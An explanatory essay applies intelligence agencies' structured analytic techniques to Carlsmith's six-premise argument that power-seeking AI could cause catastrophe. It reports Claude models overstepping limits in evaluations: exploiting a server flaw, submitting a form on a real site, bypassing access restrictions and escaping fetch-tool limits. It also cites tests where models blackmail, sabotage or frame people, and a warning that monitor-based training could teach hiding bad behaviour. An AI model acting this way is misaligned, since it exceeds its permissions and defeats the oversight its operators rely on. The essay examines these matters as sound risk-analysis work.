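# Structured analytic techniques applied to arguments for AI catastrophe

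## The techniques, the argument they are applied to, and how judgments are scored

Structured analytic techniques are set procedures for laying out an analyst's assumptions, evidence and alternatives so that others can check them. Intelligence agencies use them on questions such as whether a foreign government is building a nuclear weapon, where the evidence is incomplete and the other side may be hiding information. An analyst might list every belief that a conclusion depends on, rate how well each report fits several rival explanations, or assign a colleague to argue against the draft.

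The argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe is similar. It has many steps, relies more on judgment than on data, and includes several premises that sound plausible but concern things nobody can yet observe. Almost nobody has tested the techniques on such arguments. Nearly all the evidence comes from other kinds of task, and much of the difficulty is in deciding how far it applies to these arguments.

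### How the techniques came into use

Richards Heuer did much of the groundwork for structured analytic techniques. Between 1978 and 1986 he wrote articles for internal use at the CIA's Directorate of Intelligence, the branch that writes the agency's assessments. The CIA later republished them as *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), which explains to working analysts what cognitive psychology has found about how people judge from incomplete and ambiguous information. Heuer wanted analysts to examine how they reach their judgments as well as the judgments themselves.

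Douglas MacEachin, who ran the directorate from 1993 to 1996, wrote the foreword to Heuer's book. In it he described a failure he thought any veteran would recognise, in which experts reason validly from plausible premises and agree almost unanimously, but are completely wrong because one premise is false. He suggested that in some of these cases the false premise was a conclusion from earlier reasoning rather than an observation, and that the agency already had information that should have cast doubt on it. MacEachin thought Heuer's research seriously challenged the usual remedy of calling for more expertise, since experts fall into the same traps as everyone else and their confidence can make the results worse.

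Others at the CIA also tried to improve its analysis. Jack Davis, a CIA veteran, recalls in the introduction to Heuer's book that Robert Gates, head of the directorate from 1982 to 1986, personally reviewed almost every in-depth paper before publication and sent back those with poorly supported judgments. Standards rose, but analysts had no guidelines for meeting them and wasted much effort. MacEachin spent his weekends reading papers that the directorate had already published. He found that about a third of those meant to assist policymakers had no discernible argument behind their judgments, and another third had a flawed one. He responded with "linchpin analysis", which required analysts to state the assumptions their arguments depended on. Nearly all of the directorate's managers and analysts took a course on the new standards in 1996 and 1997.

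Even so, the techniques that Heuer and Davis developed remained largely optional for some years. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) write in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* that Congress mandated structured analytic techniques in the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. They trace this change to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which followed mistaken assessments that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction. Official reviews blamed both events partly on intelligence failures.

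The wording of the statute is somewhat weaker than that. Section 1017 requires the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the US intelligence agencies, to make someone responsible for ensuring that they conduct "alternative analysis", also known as "red-team analysis", where appropriate. Section 1019 sets up regular reviews of finished reports. Reviewers should check, among other things, whether the analysts expressed their uncertainty properly and kept the underlying intelligence separate from their own assumptions. Neither section names structured analytic techniques or mentions a matrix or a list of assumptions, and the agencies chose most of the procedures for meeting Congress's aims.

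They wrote those procedures down in a handbook, CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, which justifies the techniques by the complexity of international affairs, gaps and ambiguities in the information, and the limits of the human mind. Writers usually cite the 2009 edition, but an earlier one was circulating by March 2008, when the Defense Intelligence Agency issued its own *Tradecraft Primer* as a companion. Use of the techniques spread quickly. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, by Artner, Girven and Bruce of the research organisation RAND, reports that a senior Defense Intelligence Agency officer said the agency was training all its new analysts in four of them. It also reports that Marine Corps intelligence had worked with RAND on a set of 28 models and techniques for the battlefield.

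The official guide sorts the techniques into three families, which Artner and colleagues summarise. Diagnostic techniques make assumptions and logical arguments more transparent, contrarian techniques challenge current thinking, and imaginative techniques encourage new perspectives and alternative scenarios. Three procedures matter most for arguments about AI:

- The key assumptions check, a diagnostic technique, lists the beliefs a conclusion depends on and asks of each how well supported it is and what would follow if it were false.
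- Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), also diagnostic, is a matrix that rates each item of evidence against each rival hypothesis and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.
- Red-teaming assigns people to attack an argument or plan, and includes the contrarian technique of devil's advocacy, in which the critic argues against the favoured view because someone has told them to, whatever they believe.

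The term "red team analysis" has several meanings. In the official guide, it is an imaginative technique in which analysts try to think as an adversary would. In the 2004 act, it means alternative analysis in general. AI companies use "red-teaming" to mean attacking a model to find its faults, which is a different activity from criticising an argument.

### The six-premise argument

The most convenient argument to try the techniques on is Joe Carlsmith's, because he has already divided it into steps. Carlsmith, then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, published it in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Its conclusion is that by 2070 power-seeking AI systems will have caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

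In the table, "powerful planning systems" are systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also model the world accurately enough to represent how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans. The table gives Carlsmith's original probability for each premise, and the last column gives the product of the probabilities up to and including that row.

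| By 2070, and supposing the earlier premises are true | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful planning systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, once deployed, than to build systems that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
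| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Each figure after the first is a conditional probability, the probability that one thing is true if another is. Suppose powerful planning systems become feasible in 65 of 100 possible futures. The 80% for premise 2 applies only to those 65, so strong incentives exist in 52 of them, and premise 3 holds in 40% of those 52. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and the same rule applies at each step down the column.

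Ignoring the conditions attached to these probabilities leads to large mistakes. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 is the probability that humanity loses power if AI systems have already done over a trillion dollars of damage. In 2021, he put the probability that all of the first five premises come true at about 5.4%.

Carlsmith explained some of his six figures more fully than others. For premise 1, he relied on a forecast of AI progress that he did not defend in the report, and he invited readers to substitute their own. He put premise 2 at 80% because planning and an understanding of power seem useful for so many tasks; most of the remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems do the work instead. He found premise 3 harder to judge. He thought a fully safe system would be very hard to build, but a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it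 actually meets, and developers have reasons to hold back one they doubt. If premise 3 is true, unsafe but tempting systems are probably available, so he put premise 4 at 65%. He went no higher partly because he expected smaller accidents to come first and serve as warnings. He called the difference between premises 4 and 5 very big, since a trillion dollars of damage is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of the end of human control. He admitted that he had not thought much about premise 6.

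Carlsmith asked readers to hold these estimates very lightly. Multiplying his low-end and high-end values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He also treated the product as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises holding, and he would have added a percentage point or two for that. In a May 2022 note, he reported that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he left the six original numbers in place, so the version people usually discuss still gives his earlier estimate. People dispute whether multiplying the premises' probabilities is a sound way to reach such an estimate, and Carlsmith listed several of the concerns himself.

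### Accuracy, calibration and coherence

Researchers must score judgments to find out whether a technique improves them. Studies repeatedly use three standards, and a person can do well on one while failing another.

Accuracy is closeness to the truth. If a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance, the forecast is off by 20 percentage points if it rains and by 80 if it doesn't. Some problems have a correct probability to compare answers with. If a bag of 100 marbles contains 30 red ones, the probability of drawing a red one is 30%, so someone who answers 45% is off by 15 points. The mean absolute error, which Mandel and colleagues used with intelligence analysts, is the average of these distances over many judgments.

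Calibration is measured over a set of forecasts. If it rains on about 70% of the days to which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, those forecasts are well calibrated. If it rains on 90% of them, the forecasts are underconfident, as Mandel and Barnes found in 2014 for intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

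A person's probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with one another. Suppose three candidates are standing for one post and someone gives them chances of 50%, 40% and 30%. Those add up to 120%, so we can tell before the result is known that at least one figure is wrong. Coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong. For example, 98%, 1% and 1% add up to 100% even if the candidate given 98% has already withdrawn.

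Of the three, only coherence can be checked now for a forecast about 2070, and Carlsmith began to check his own. In an appendix, he restated the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, close to the 5.1% from the original six premises. But he had deliberately tried to make the two versions agree and was used to thinking in terms of the six, so the match gives little independent support to either number. It also doesn't show whether 5% is close to the truth.

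The accuracy of judgments about AI catastrophe can't be measured yet, because the outcome lies in the future and the correct probability can't be calculated as it can for drawing marbles from a bag with known contents. Calibration is also hard to assess because it requires many comparable forecasts, and a loss of human control over AI has no precedent.

Waiting until 2070 would provide little evidence about which forecasts were better. If a catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score them. If none happens, a forecaster who had said 5% will have given that outcome a 95% chance, and one who had said 10% will have given it 90%, which favours the first by only 1.06 to 1. Favouring one of these two forecasters over the other by 20 to 1 would take, on average, roughly 150 to 180 comparable cases.

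Some premises could be settled well before 2070, such as whether powerful planning systems are feasible or whether AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, but each is a single event. Carlsmith also warned that he had not worded his premises precisely enough for a prediction market to settle them, so two people might look at the same world and disagree about whether premise 3 had come true. Premise 6 is partly a moral question about what makes a future good, and no observation would settle that part.

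Evidence about the techniques therefore has to come from tasks whose answers can be checked, such as forecasting questions that resolve within months or a few years, or artificial problems with calculable solutions. For example, Mandel and colleagues described a fictional region with four tribes to 50 British intelligence analysts and asked them how likely it was that a detained man belonged to each tribe. The analysts received each tribe's share of the population, twelve clues, and how common each clue was in every tribe, which is enough to calculate the correct probabilities.

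The agencies' own records provide little of the missing evidence. Their quality programmes grade a sample of finished reports, but Artner and colleagues found that these programmes do not assess whether the analysis was accurate. In RAND's small pilot review, reports that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes and implications than those that did not. That breadth is useful to a policymaker, but a report can cover more possibilities and still assign them the wrong probabilities.

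Results from the tribe problem need care when applied to AI, because the tribe problem gives exact population shares and clue frequencies, while the six-premise argument gives neither. A technique might score badly on the tribe problem because it uses those figures poorly, which would matter less where no such figures exist. A technique that helps by making better use of good numbers may also have little to offer when the numbers are guesses.

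## Listing and testing key assumptions

Analysts often don't notice the assumptions that their conclusions depend on. In 2002, police hunting a sniper around Washington, D.C., were looking for a white man with military training who acted alone and drove a white van. *Key Assumptions Check*, an online guide to the technique, examines each assumption in that description. At the time, it was very likely but not certain that the sniper was a man and that he acted alone. Ruling out suspects who weren't white carried some risk, and the police had too little evidence to rule out people without military training. A credible witness had reported the van, but the Washington suburbs had more than 70,000 white vans. The sniper turned out to be a Black man who had an accomplice and used a blue Chevrolet Caprice.

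The example makes the technique look more useful than it would have been, because whoever graded those assumptions already knew which ones were wrong. At best, a check in 2002 would have given the police a reason to keep looking at other cars, without pointing them to a Caprice.

### How the check works

The CIA primer describes four steps for checking key assumptions. Analysts first write down their current conclusion where everyone can see it. They then list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold. They challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it holds under all conditions. Finally, they cut the list to the premises the conclusion needs and work out what information would show each one to be false.

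Heuer and Randolph Pherson turned these steps into a meeting in a handbook. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021) reprints long extracts from it. The organiser brings together the people working on the issue and a few outsiders, because the regular team already shares a way of seeing the problem. Participants bring their own lists or begin by writing assumptions silently on index cards, so that nobody just follows the first speaker. The organiser copies everything onto a whiteboard, and the group works backwards from the conclusion to find more. Journalists' standard questions help with this. For example, the group can ask whether it is assuming that it knows who all the key players are, or that nothing has changed since its last report.

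The group then asks five things about each assumption:

- What reasons do we have for believing it?
- Under what conditions would it fail?
- Was it once true but since overtaken by events?
- How strongly do we believe it?
- How much of the analysis would have to change if it turned out to be wrong?

Analysts use the answers to classify each assumption as basically solid, correct with some caveats, or unsupported. Heuer and Pherson call the unsupported ones "key uncertainties" and warn that many supposed assumptions fall into this group. They recommend running the check at the start of a project but think it is still worth doing just before the conclusions are released. Analysts can use the finished list to identify developments that should make them abandon an assumption and to set an upper limit on their confidence in the conclusion.

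### What the evidence from intelligence agencies amounts to

The January 2017 RAND pilot study by Artner and colleagues offers a little direct evidence about the assumptions check. They read 63 finished intelligence products. Twenty-nine were long CIA assessments posted during two weeks of July 2014, and 14 came from the National Intelligence Council, which draws on all the agencies. The other 20 were a random set of 2013 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four selected issues. Only 18 of the 63 visibly used any structured technique, most often alternative scenarios. Just one, a CIA assessment, was built around an assumptions check.

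That assessment started from a widely shared judgment on a high-priority topic and identified four assumptions it rested on. For each assumption, the analysts set out the evidence for and against, noted what they didn't know, considered what would follow if it were wrong, and looked for signs that it had once been true but no longer was. In an appendix, they gave their confidence in each assumption, recorded dissenting views and judged how much the conclusion depended on each one. Artner and colleagues thought the analysis was effective and opened up a range of plausible outcomes, but that it would suit specialists better than a senior official who wanted to know the single most likely outcome.

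Among the other products, one National Intelligence Council memo rested on a crucial assumption that the RAND team considered open to challenge, and the team thought an explicit check would have improved it. Many of the council's papers listed key assumptions near the beginning but did not test them or offer alternative hypotheses.

The RAND team compared papers with and without structured techniques against the intelligence agencies' own analytic standards, giving opinions instead of numerical scores. Results in both groups were mixed but generally successful. Papers that used the techniques were somewhat better at logical argument and at separating assumptions from judgments, and that separation was clearest where analysts had explicitly checked their assumptions. Papers that used the techniques were also clearly better at considering alternatives. The team did not rate the papers' accuracy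 or their consistency over time.

These ratings are weak evidence that the techniques cause better analysis. A paper built around alternative scenarios is almost bound to be rated well for considering alternatives. The reviewers could see which papers had used a technique, and analysts may have chosen techniques when they had more time or a more suitable topic. Some analysts may also have checked their assumptions without mentioning it. Artner and colleagues presented the study as a demonstration of how to do a larger one, and warned against applying its findings to intelligence products in general. Almost everyone they interviewed said that many analysts find the techniques too slow, especially for work with short deadlines, although supporters replied that using them early saves time in editing and coordination.

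A controlled experiment on the key assumptions check would give the same questions to analysts who use it and to similar analysts who don't, then compare their answers with the truth. Artner and colleagues list earlier experiments on structured hypothesis testing, ACH, scenarios and devil's advocacy, but none on this check alone. Their list is from before 2017, so someone may have run one since. Without such a test, the case for the check is mainly that it targets a known weakness in human reasoning and seems to help with it, which Heuer and Pherson, quoted by Artner and colleagues, call "face validity".

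The results of even a good experiment might not apply to every agency, because trainers teach different things under the same names. Borg and Gustafson (2025), in *Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations*, drew on the training of Norwegian intelligence specialists, feedback from Ukrainian officers and research in Britain. They found that Americans treat the techniques as separate tools, while Europeans treat them as parts of a broader research method. They argue that researchers often overlook this difference and so misjudge how well the techniques work.

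Checking a long argument in pieces can mean missing evidence that appears elsewhere in it. *Key Assumptions Check* describes how Scott Roberts used GPT-4 to find the assumptions in a report on North Korean IT workers, which he had to split up because it was too long for the model to read at once. The model found about 30 assumptions of varying quality, but it often missed evidence for them in other parts of the report. Newer models can read far more text at once, but people can make the same mistake when they examine a long argument about AI one premise at a time.

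### The six premises in December 2026

Carlsmith states his conclusion and premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, so an analyst running the check in December 2026 could begin by grading the premises. The table uses Heuer and Pherson's three categories. Other analysts might grade some premises differently.

| Premise | Grade | Evidence so far | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
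| 1. Powerful planning systems are feasible and affordable. | Basically solid | Capable agents are on sale | Agents fail outside a few fields such as software and mathematics |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | Basically solid | Companies compete to build them | Developers switch to collections of narrow tools |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones. | Unsupported or questionable | Some, mostly indirect | A cheap training method keeps working in unfamiliar situations, or such methods keep failing |
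| 4. Deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage. | Unsupported or questionable | Nothing on this scale | Unintended power-seeking causes losses in the billions |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power. | Unsupported or questionable | Almost none | A system keeps running despite determined efforts to shut it down |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | Correct with some caveats | Mostly a moral question | A persuasive case that such a future could still be good |

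Events have largely settled the first two premises. AI agents are in wide commercial use and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. Carlsmith required only that the systems beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power. His definition also covers how well a system represents the effects of gaining or losing power over people, which observers can't easily judge. His main doubt about incentives was that collections of narrow systems might be used instead, but companies have mostly invested in general-purpose models.

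If we raise those two premises to 100% and keep Carlsmith's other numbers, the product goes from about 5% to about 10%. This further assumes that the other numbers still apply, which is doubtful. Carlsmith chose them for futures in which powerful planning systems might arrive at any time before 2070, so they need to be reconsidered if the systems arrive early. Early arrival leaves less time to work out how to make the systems safe, and more decades before his deadline in which something could go wrong. But it also lets researchers study real systems, which might make the safety problem easier.

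Premise 3 is harder to grade because it is a comparison. Companies already sell models that mostly do what users ask, which counts somewhat against the premise. But in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind safety plan, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) also prepare for training that fails to produce a model that behaves as intended. They would then treat the model as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting its access. They also warn that using a monitor's verdicts in training could teach a system to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Such a system would look safe enough to deploy, which is the situation premise 3 describes. The warning is a reason for caution, but it does not establish how often training goes wrong in this way or how hard that would be to prevent.

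No AI system has done anything close to a trillion dollars of damage. This is weak evidence against premise 4, because capable agents have been in wide use only briefly and the premise has until 2070 to come true. There are arguments for premise 5 but almost no observations that bear on it.

### Assumptions that Carlsmith did not list

The check also covers unstated assumptions. One of the most important is that people will have time to act on warnings from smaller accidents before much more capable systems arrive. Carlsmith's estimate for premise 4 relies partly on such warnings.

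Two assessments from November 2026 make that less safe to assume. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data at the AI company Anthropic. Its "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. The other assessment is the "Q3.5 Timelines Update" from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. All its contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

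An analyst should be careful about counting these as two separate confirmations, because METR studied one company and the forecasters' main evidence is also an estimate that AI is speeding up research at one lab. Outsiders can't fully check METR's work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, the assumption that years will pass between a serious warning and a much more dangerous system would be hard to keep calling "basically solid". It was more reasonable in 2021, and Heuer and Pherson's question about assumptions that were once true is meant to catch such changes. Doubting this assumption would raise Carlsmith's estimate, because it was one of his reasons for keeping the estimate low.

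The question about key players turns up a different gap. Shah and colleagues describe four broad ways in which AI could do severe harm:

- *Misuse:* a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm.
- *Misalignment:* the system knowingly does something harmful that its developer did not intend.
- *Mistakes:* the system causes harm without realising that it will.
- *Structural risks:* many people, organisations or AI systems interact in a way that causes harm, with no single one at fault.

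Carlsmith's argument is mainly about misalignment. If premise 3 were false, his argument would fail, but a catastrophe through misuse would still be possible. An analyst who finds a false premise should therefore ask whether its being false rules out a catastrophe or only one route to it.

A system that plans well might not pursue the same aims from one situation to the next. Such a system could still do a lot of damage, but it is less clear that it would sustain the long effort to gain and keep power that premise 5 seems to require.

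### The assumptions Google DeepMind has published

Developers rely on assumptions too. Shah and colleagues state four of theirs and give the consequences of each for their plan, which covers systems that match or beat 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" lists the assumptions behind its safety plan. One is that nothing fundamental limits AI to human ability. The paper cites AlphaFold, whose intuitive grasp of proteins it says already far exceeds any human's. People can't reliably supervise something much more capable than themselves, so the plan uses AI to help with oversight. Another assumption is that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. The date is highly uncertain, so the plan favours safety measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods. A third, based on research into economic growth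 models, is that AI could plausibly automate AI research and set off a cycle of faster and faster progress. Safety researchers would then have little time to react and might have to hand some of their own work to AI.

The fourth assumption is continuity. Shah and colleagues expect no large, sudden jumps in general capability as long as the inputs, such as computing power and research effort, grow fairly gradually. Gradual progress would let DeepMind test its methods on each generation of systems and correct them before the next.

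Continuity is the only one of the four assumptions that is dangerous to get wrong. The other three are that something could happen, so if it doesn't, DeepMind will mostly have prepared for a problem that came late or never came. The drawback is that a developer with decades to spare might prefer approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees, which Shah and colleagues accept might not be ready in time. But if continuity fails, DeepMind could face a system that its earlier tests had not prepared it for. In the extreme case where AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, Shah and colleagues say they would very probably have failed to foresee some major problem.

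METR's findings fit the assumption about acceleration, although a doubling at one company is far from a runaway cycle. The findings don't contradict continuity, because Shah and colleagues deliberately put no limit on how fast progress goes month to month. If AI does more of the research, research effort has grown, and they would expect faster progress. This makes continuity hard to disprove, since a defender could explain almost any leap as the result of automated research. Better evidence against continuity would be a big jump, not foreshadowed in earlier tests, between two models that took similar computing power and research effort.

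Once safeguards against misuse are in place, Shah and colleagues also plan for DeepMind to write out a detailed argument that the safeguards are sufficient, identify the assumptions it depends on and try to break them. They recommend that the people attacking the assumptions be separate from those who built the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. This works for an assumption such as "our filters block these requests", which a team can test now, but nobody can run that kind of test on premise 5.

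### Weights and shared assumptions

Heuer and Pherson ask how confident analysts are in each assumption and how much depends on it, but they give no rule for combining the answers. Suppose an argument needs six assumptions, and each has a 90% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all six are true is 53%. If each has a 70% chance, it is 12%. An analyst could reasonably describe either set as "correct with some caveats". In the table above, premises 3, 4 and 5 all get the same grade, although there is more evidence for premise 3 than for premise 5. The CIA assessment in RAND's sample dealt with part of this problem by judging how critical each assumption was, but readers still can't tell from the list alone how likely the conclusion is.

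The check is also poor at finding assumptions that everyone shares. Silent brainstorming stops people from copying one another, but it can't produce a card for a belief that nobody has thought to question. The range of views within a group can also understate its real uncertainty, as the AI Futures Project's forecasts show. Before the November update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that AI capable of replacing the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all of them expect it in 2027. A reader who had taken the spread of their earlier views as the range of reasonable opinion would have missed the date they all later chose. The new forecasts may be wrong too, and the authors' agreement does not rule out another shared assumption.

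Analysts usually bring in outside critics to help test their assumptions. Heuer and Pherson suggest inviting respected analysts who know the subject in general but are not committed to any set of assumptions about it. Such people may be hard to find for arguments about AI catastrophe, because many who know the arguments well enough to question them have already taken a side.

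## The competing-hypotheses matrix, step by step

Someone who checks a conclusion's assumptions one by one may never ask whether the same evidence fits a different conclusion just as well. Heuer devised the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to make analysts ask this. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book, he wrote that most analysts start with the answer they suspect is right and look for information that supports it. They usually find plenty, but much of it would support other answers too. Comparing all the answers at once would help, but few people can keep five or seven in mind along with the evidence for each, so Heuer put the answers and the evidence in a table.

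### The eight steps

1. List every reasonable hypothesis, preferably with a group of people who see the problem differently. More than seven may be unmanageable.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include your own assumptions, and anything that should have happened by now but hasn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Work along each row, asking how well that item fits each hypothesis.
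4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart. Keep a separate list of what you removed.
5. Work down each column and try to reject hypotheses. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Find the few items that drive the result, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones you don't favour.
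8. Say in advance which future events would change your mind.

Heuer thought the third step was perhaps the most important, and the one analysts were most likely to misunderstand. Its purpose is to find diagnostic evidence, which is much more likely under one hypothesis than under its rivals. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but learns little about which illness it is, because many illnesses cause fever. In his sample matrix, Heuer used invented evidence to assess whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. He gave no diagnostic value to Saddam Hussein's public statement about retaliation, since Saddam might not do what he said. Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents were diagnostic, because Iraq would be more likely to make them if it was planning an attack.

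The fifth step follows from the same idea. Anyone can list many facts that fit a favourite hypothesis, since most of them will fit its rivals too. Facts that clearly conflict with a reasonable hypothesis are harder to find, so Heuer gave them much more weight.

Heuer also warned analysts not to drop a hypothesis in the first step just because nothing supports it yet. Such a hypothesis is unproven, but it isn't disproved unless there is positive evidence against it. For example, before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, US intelligence had reported no indication that it would do so soon. Heuer thought ACH would have made analysts consider that India was preparing a test and hiding the preparations, and then ask whether they could expect to see any signs of them.

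### What the scoring rule leaves out

Heuer let analysts choose their own symbols for the matrix. In the version Mandel and colleagues describe, analysts rate how well each item fits each hypothesis on a scale from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), with 0 for neutral or not applicable. They then add up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis whose total is closest to zero ranks first.

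Mandel and colleagues give an example with five items of evidence. Hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. Only negative ratings count toward the score, so A scores −2 and B scores −1. B ranks higher, although four items strongly support A and almost nothing supports B.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising beliefs, uses all five items. For two hypotheses and a body of evidence E, it is:

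P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

The first ratio on the right compares how likely the hypotheses were before the evidence came in, and the second compares how likely the evidence was under each hypothesis. To apply this to the example, we need to turn the ratings into probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a rating of 2 means a 90% chance of seeing the item if the hypothesis is true, and that 1, 0, −1 and −2 mean 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%.

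| Item | Chance of seeing it if A is true | Chance of seeing it if B is true | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 90% | 70% | 1.29 |
| 4 | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 10% | 30% | 0.33 |
| All five, if independent | 6.6% | 2.6% | 2.5 |

The evidence favours A by 2.5 to 1, but ACH ranks B above A. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely and one of them must be true, A now has a 71% chance and B has 29%.

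If there were less than a 4% chance of seeing the fifth item under A, B would come out ahead under Bayes' rule too. Heuer's advice to look for evidence against a hypothesis therefore works well when that evidence is close to decisive. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the scoring rule comes from misapplying the ideas of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can refute general laws but never prove them. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But intelligence analysts mostly ask about particular events, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and a single report rarely settles such a question.

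The rule also leaves out prior probabilities, meaning how likely each hypothesis was at the start. Suppose A began with a 20% chance and B with 80%. The same evidence would raise A to only 38%, so B would still be more likely. An analyst could add a row to the matrix for how common each kind of event is, but a rating of "consistent" doesn't distinguish a one-in-five chance from a one-in-a-thousand chance.

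ACH also has no step for checking whether items of evidence depend on one another, so three copies of one unfavourable report count against a hypothesis three times. Suppose items 1, 2 and 4 are newspaper stories that all repeat the same agency report. Together they deserve about as much weight as one story, and the evidence then favours B by about 1.3 to 1. Bayes' rule can handle this if the analyst asks how likely each item is given the earlier ones, but people often skip that work and multiply as if the items were independent. Mandel and colleagues acknowledged making the same simplification when they calculated the correct answers to their tribe problem.

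Dropping the positive ratings also gives vague hypotheses an advantage. B did well in the example partly because it had little to do with most of the evidence. A hypothesis so loose that nothing could conflict with it would score zero, the best possible score. Bayes' rule penalizes vagueness, because a hypothesis that fits any outcome can't give a high probability to the one that happened.

Even the ratings are unclear, because ACH doesn't define "consistency". Mandel and colleagues point out that analysts could take it to mean the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, or just a feeling that the two go together. The two probabilities can differ greatly. For example, nearly all professional basketball players are tall, but very few tall people play professional basketball.

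Heuer's own chapter qualifies the scoring rule. He called a count of the minuses only a rough ranking, because some evidence matters more than the rest, and told analysts that they, "not the matrix, must make the decision". He also suggested filling the cells with the probability of seeing each item if the hypothesis were true. If analysts also include prior probabilities for the hypotheses and account for dependence between items of evidence, they can use the matrix to apply Bayes' rule. We can't infer from the scoring faults how well analysts perform with the technique, but in the experiment by Mandel and colleagues, those who used it were no more accurate than those who didn't.

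### A small matrix on AI failures

The six-premise argument has a step where a matrix might help. AI systems already do things their developers don't want, and the argument needs some of those failures to develop into power-seeking. Two rival hypotheses are:

- *Growth:* as systems become more capable, alignment failures will grow into power-seeking.
- *Local:* the failures will stay local, confined to particular situations and limited in their effects.

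In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of misbehaviour by its Claude models. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

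These incidents fit both hypotheses. A system that will later seek power might well begin by getting around small obstacles, and so might one that just tries too hard to finish its task. The incidents are good evidence that alignment is imperfect, which both hypotheses already assume.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a more informative result in *Teaching Claude Why*. They used tests that put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. They then trained the model to advise users facing their own ethical dilemmas. This used about one twenty-eighth as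 much data and matched their best results from training on test-like cases, even though the advice looked very different from the tests.

That suggests developers can teach something broader than the right answers to a test. Kutasov and colleagues also compared Anthropic's released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on cases like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But it misbehaved much more often than the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude 4.6 models in situations far from its training. If failures grow with capability, the newer models should have done worse, so this result counts somewhat against the growth hypothesis. It isn't strong evidence, because Anthropic improved its safety training at the same time and the growth could still come later.

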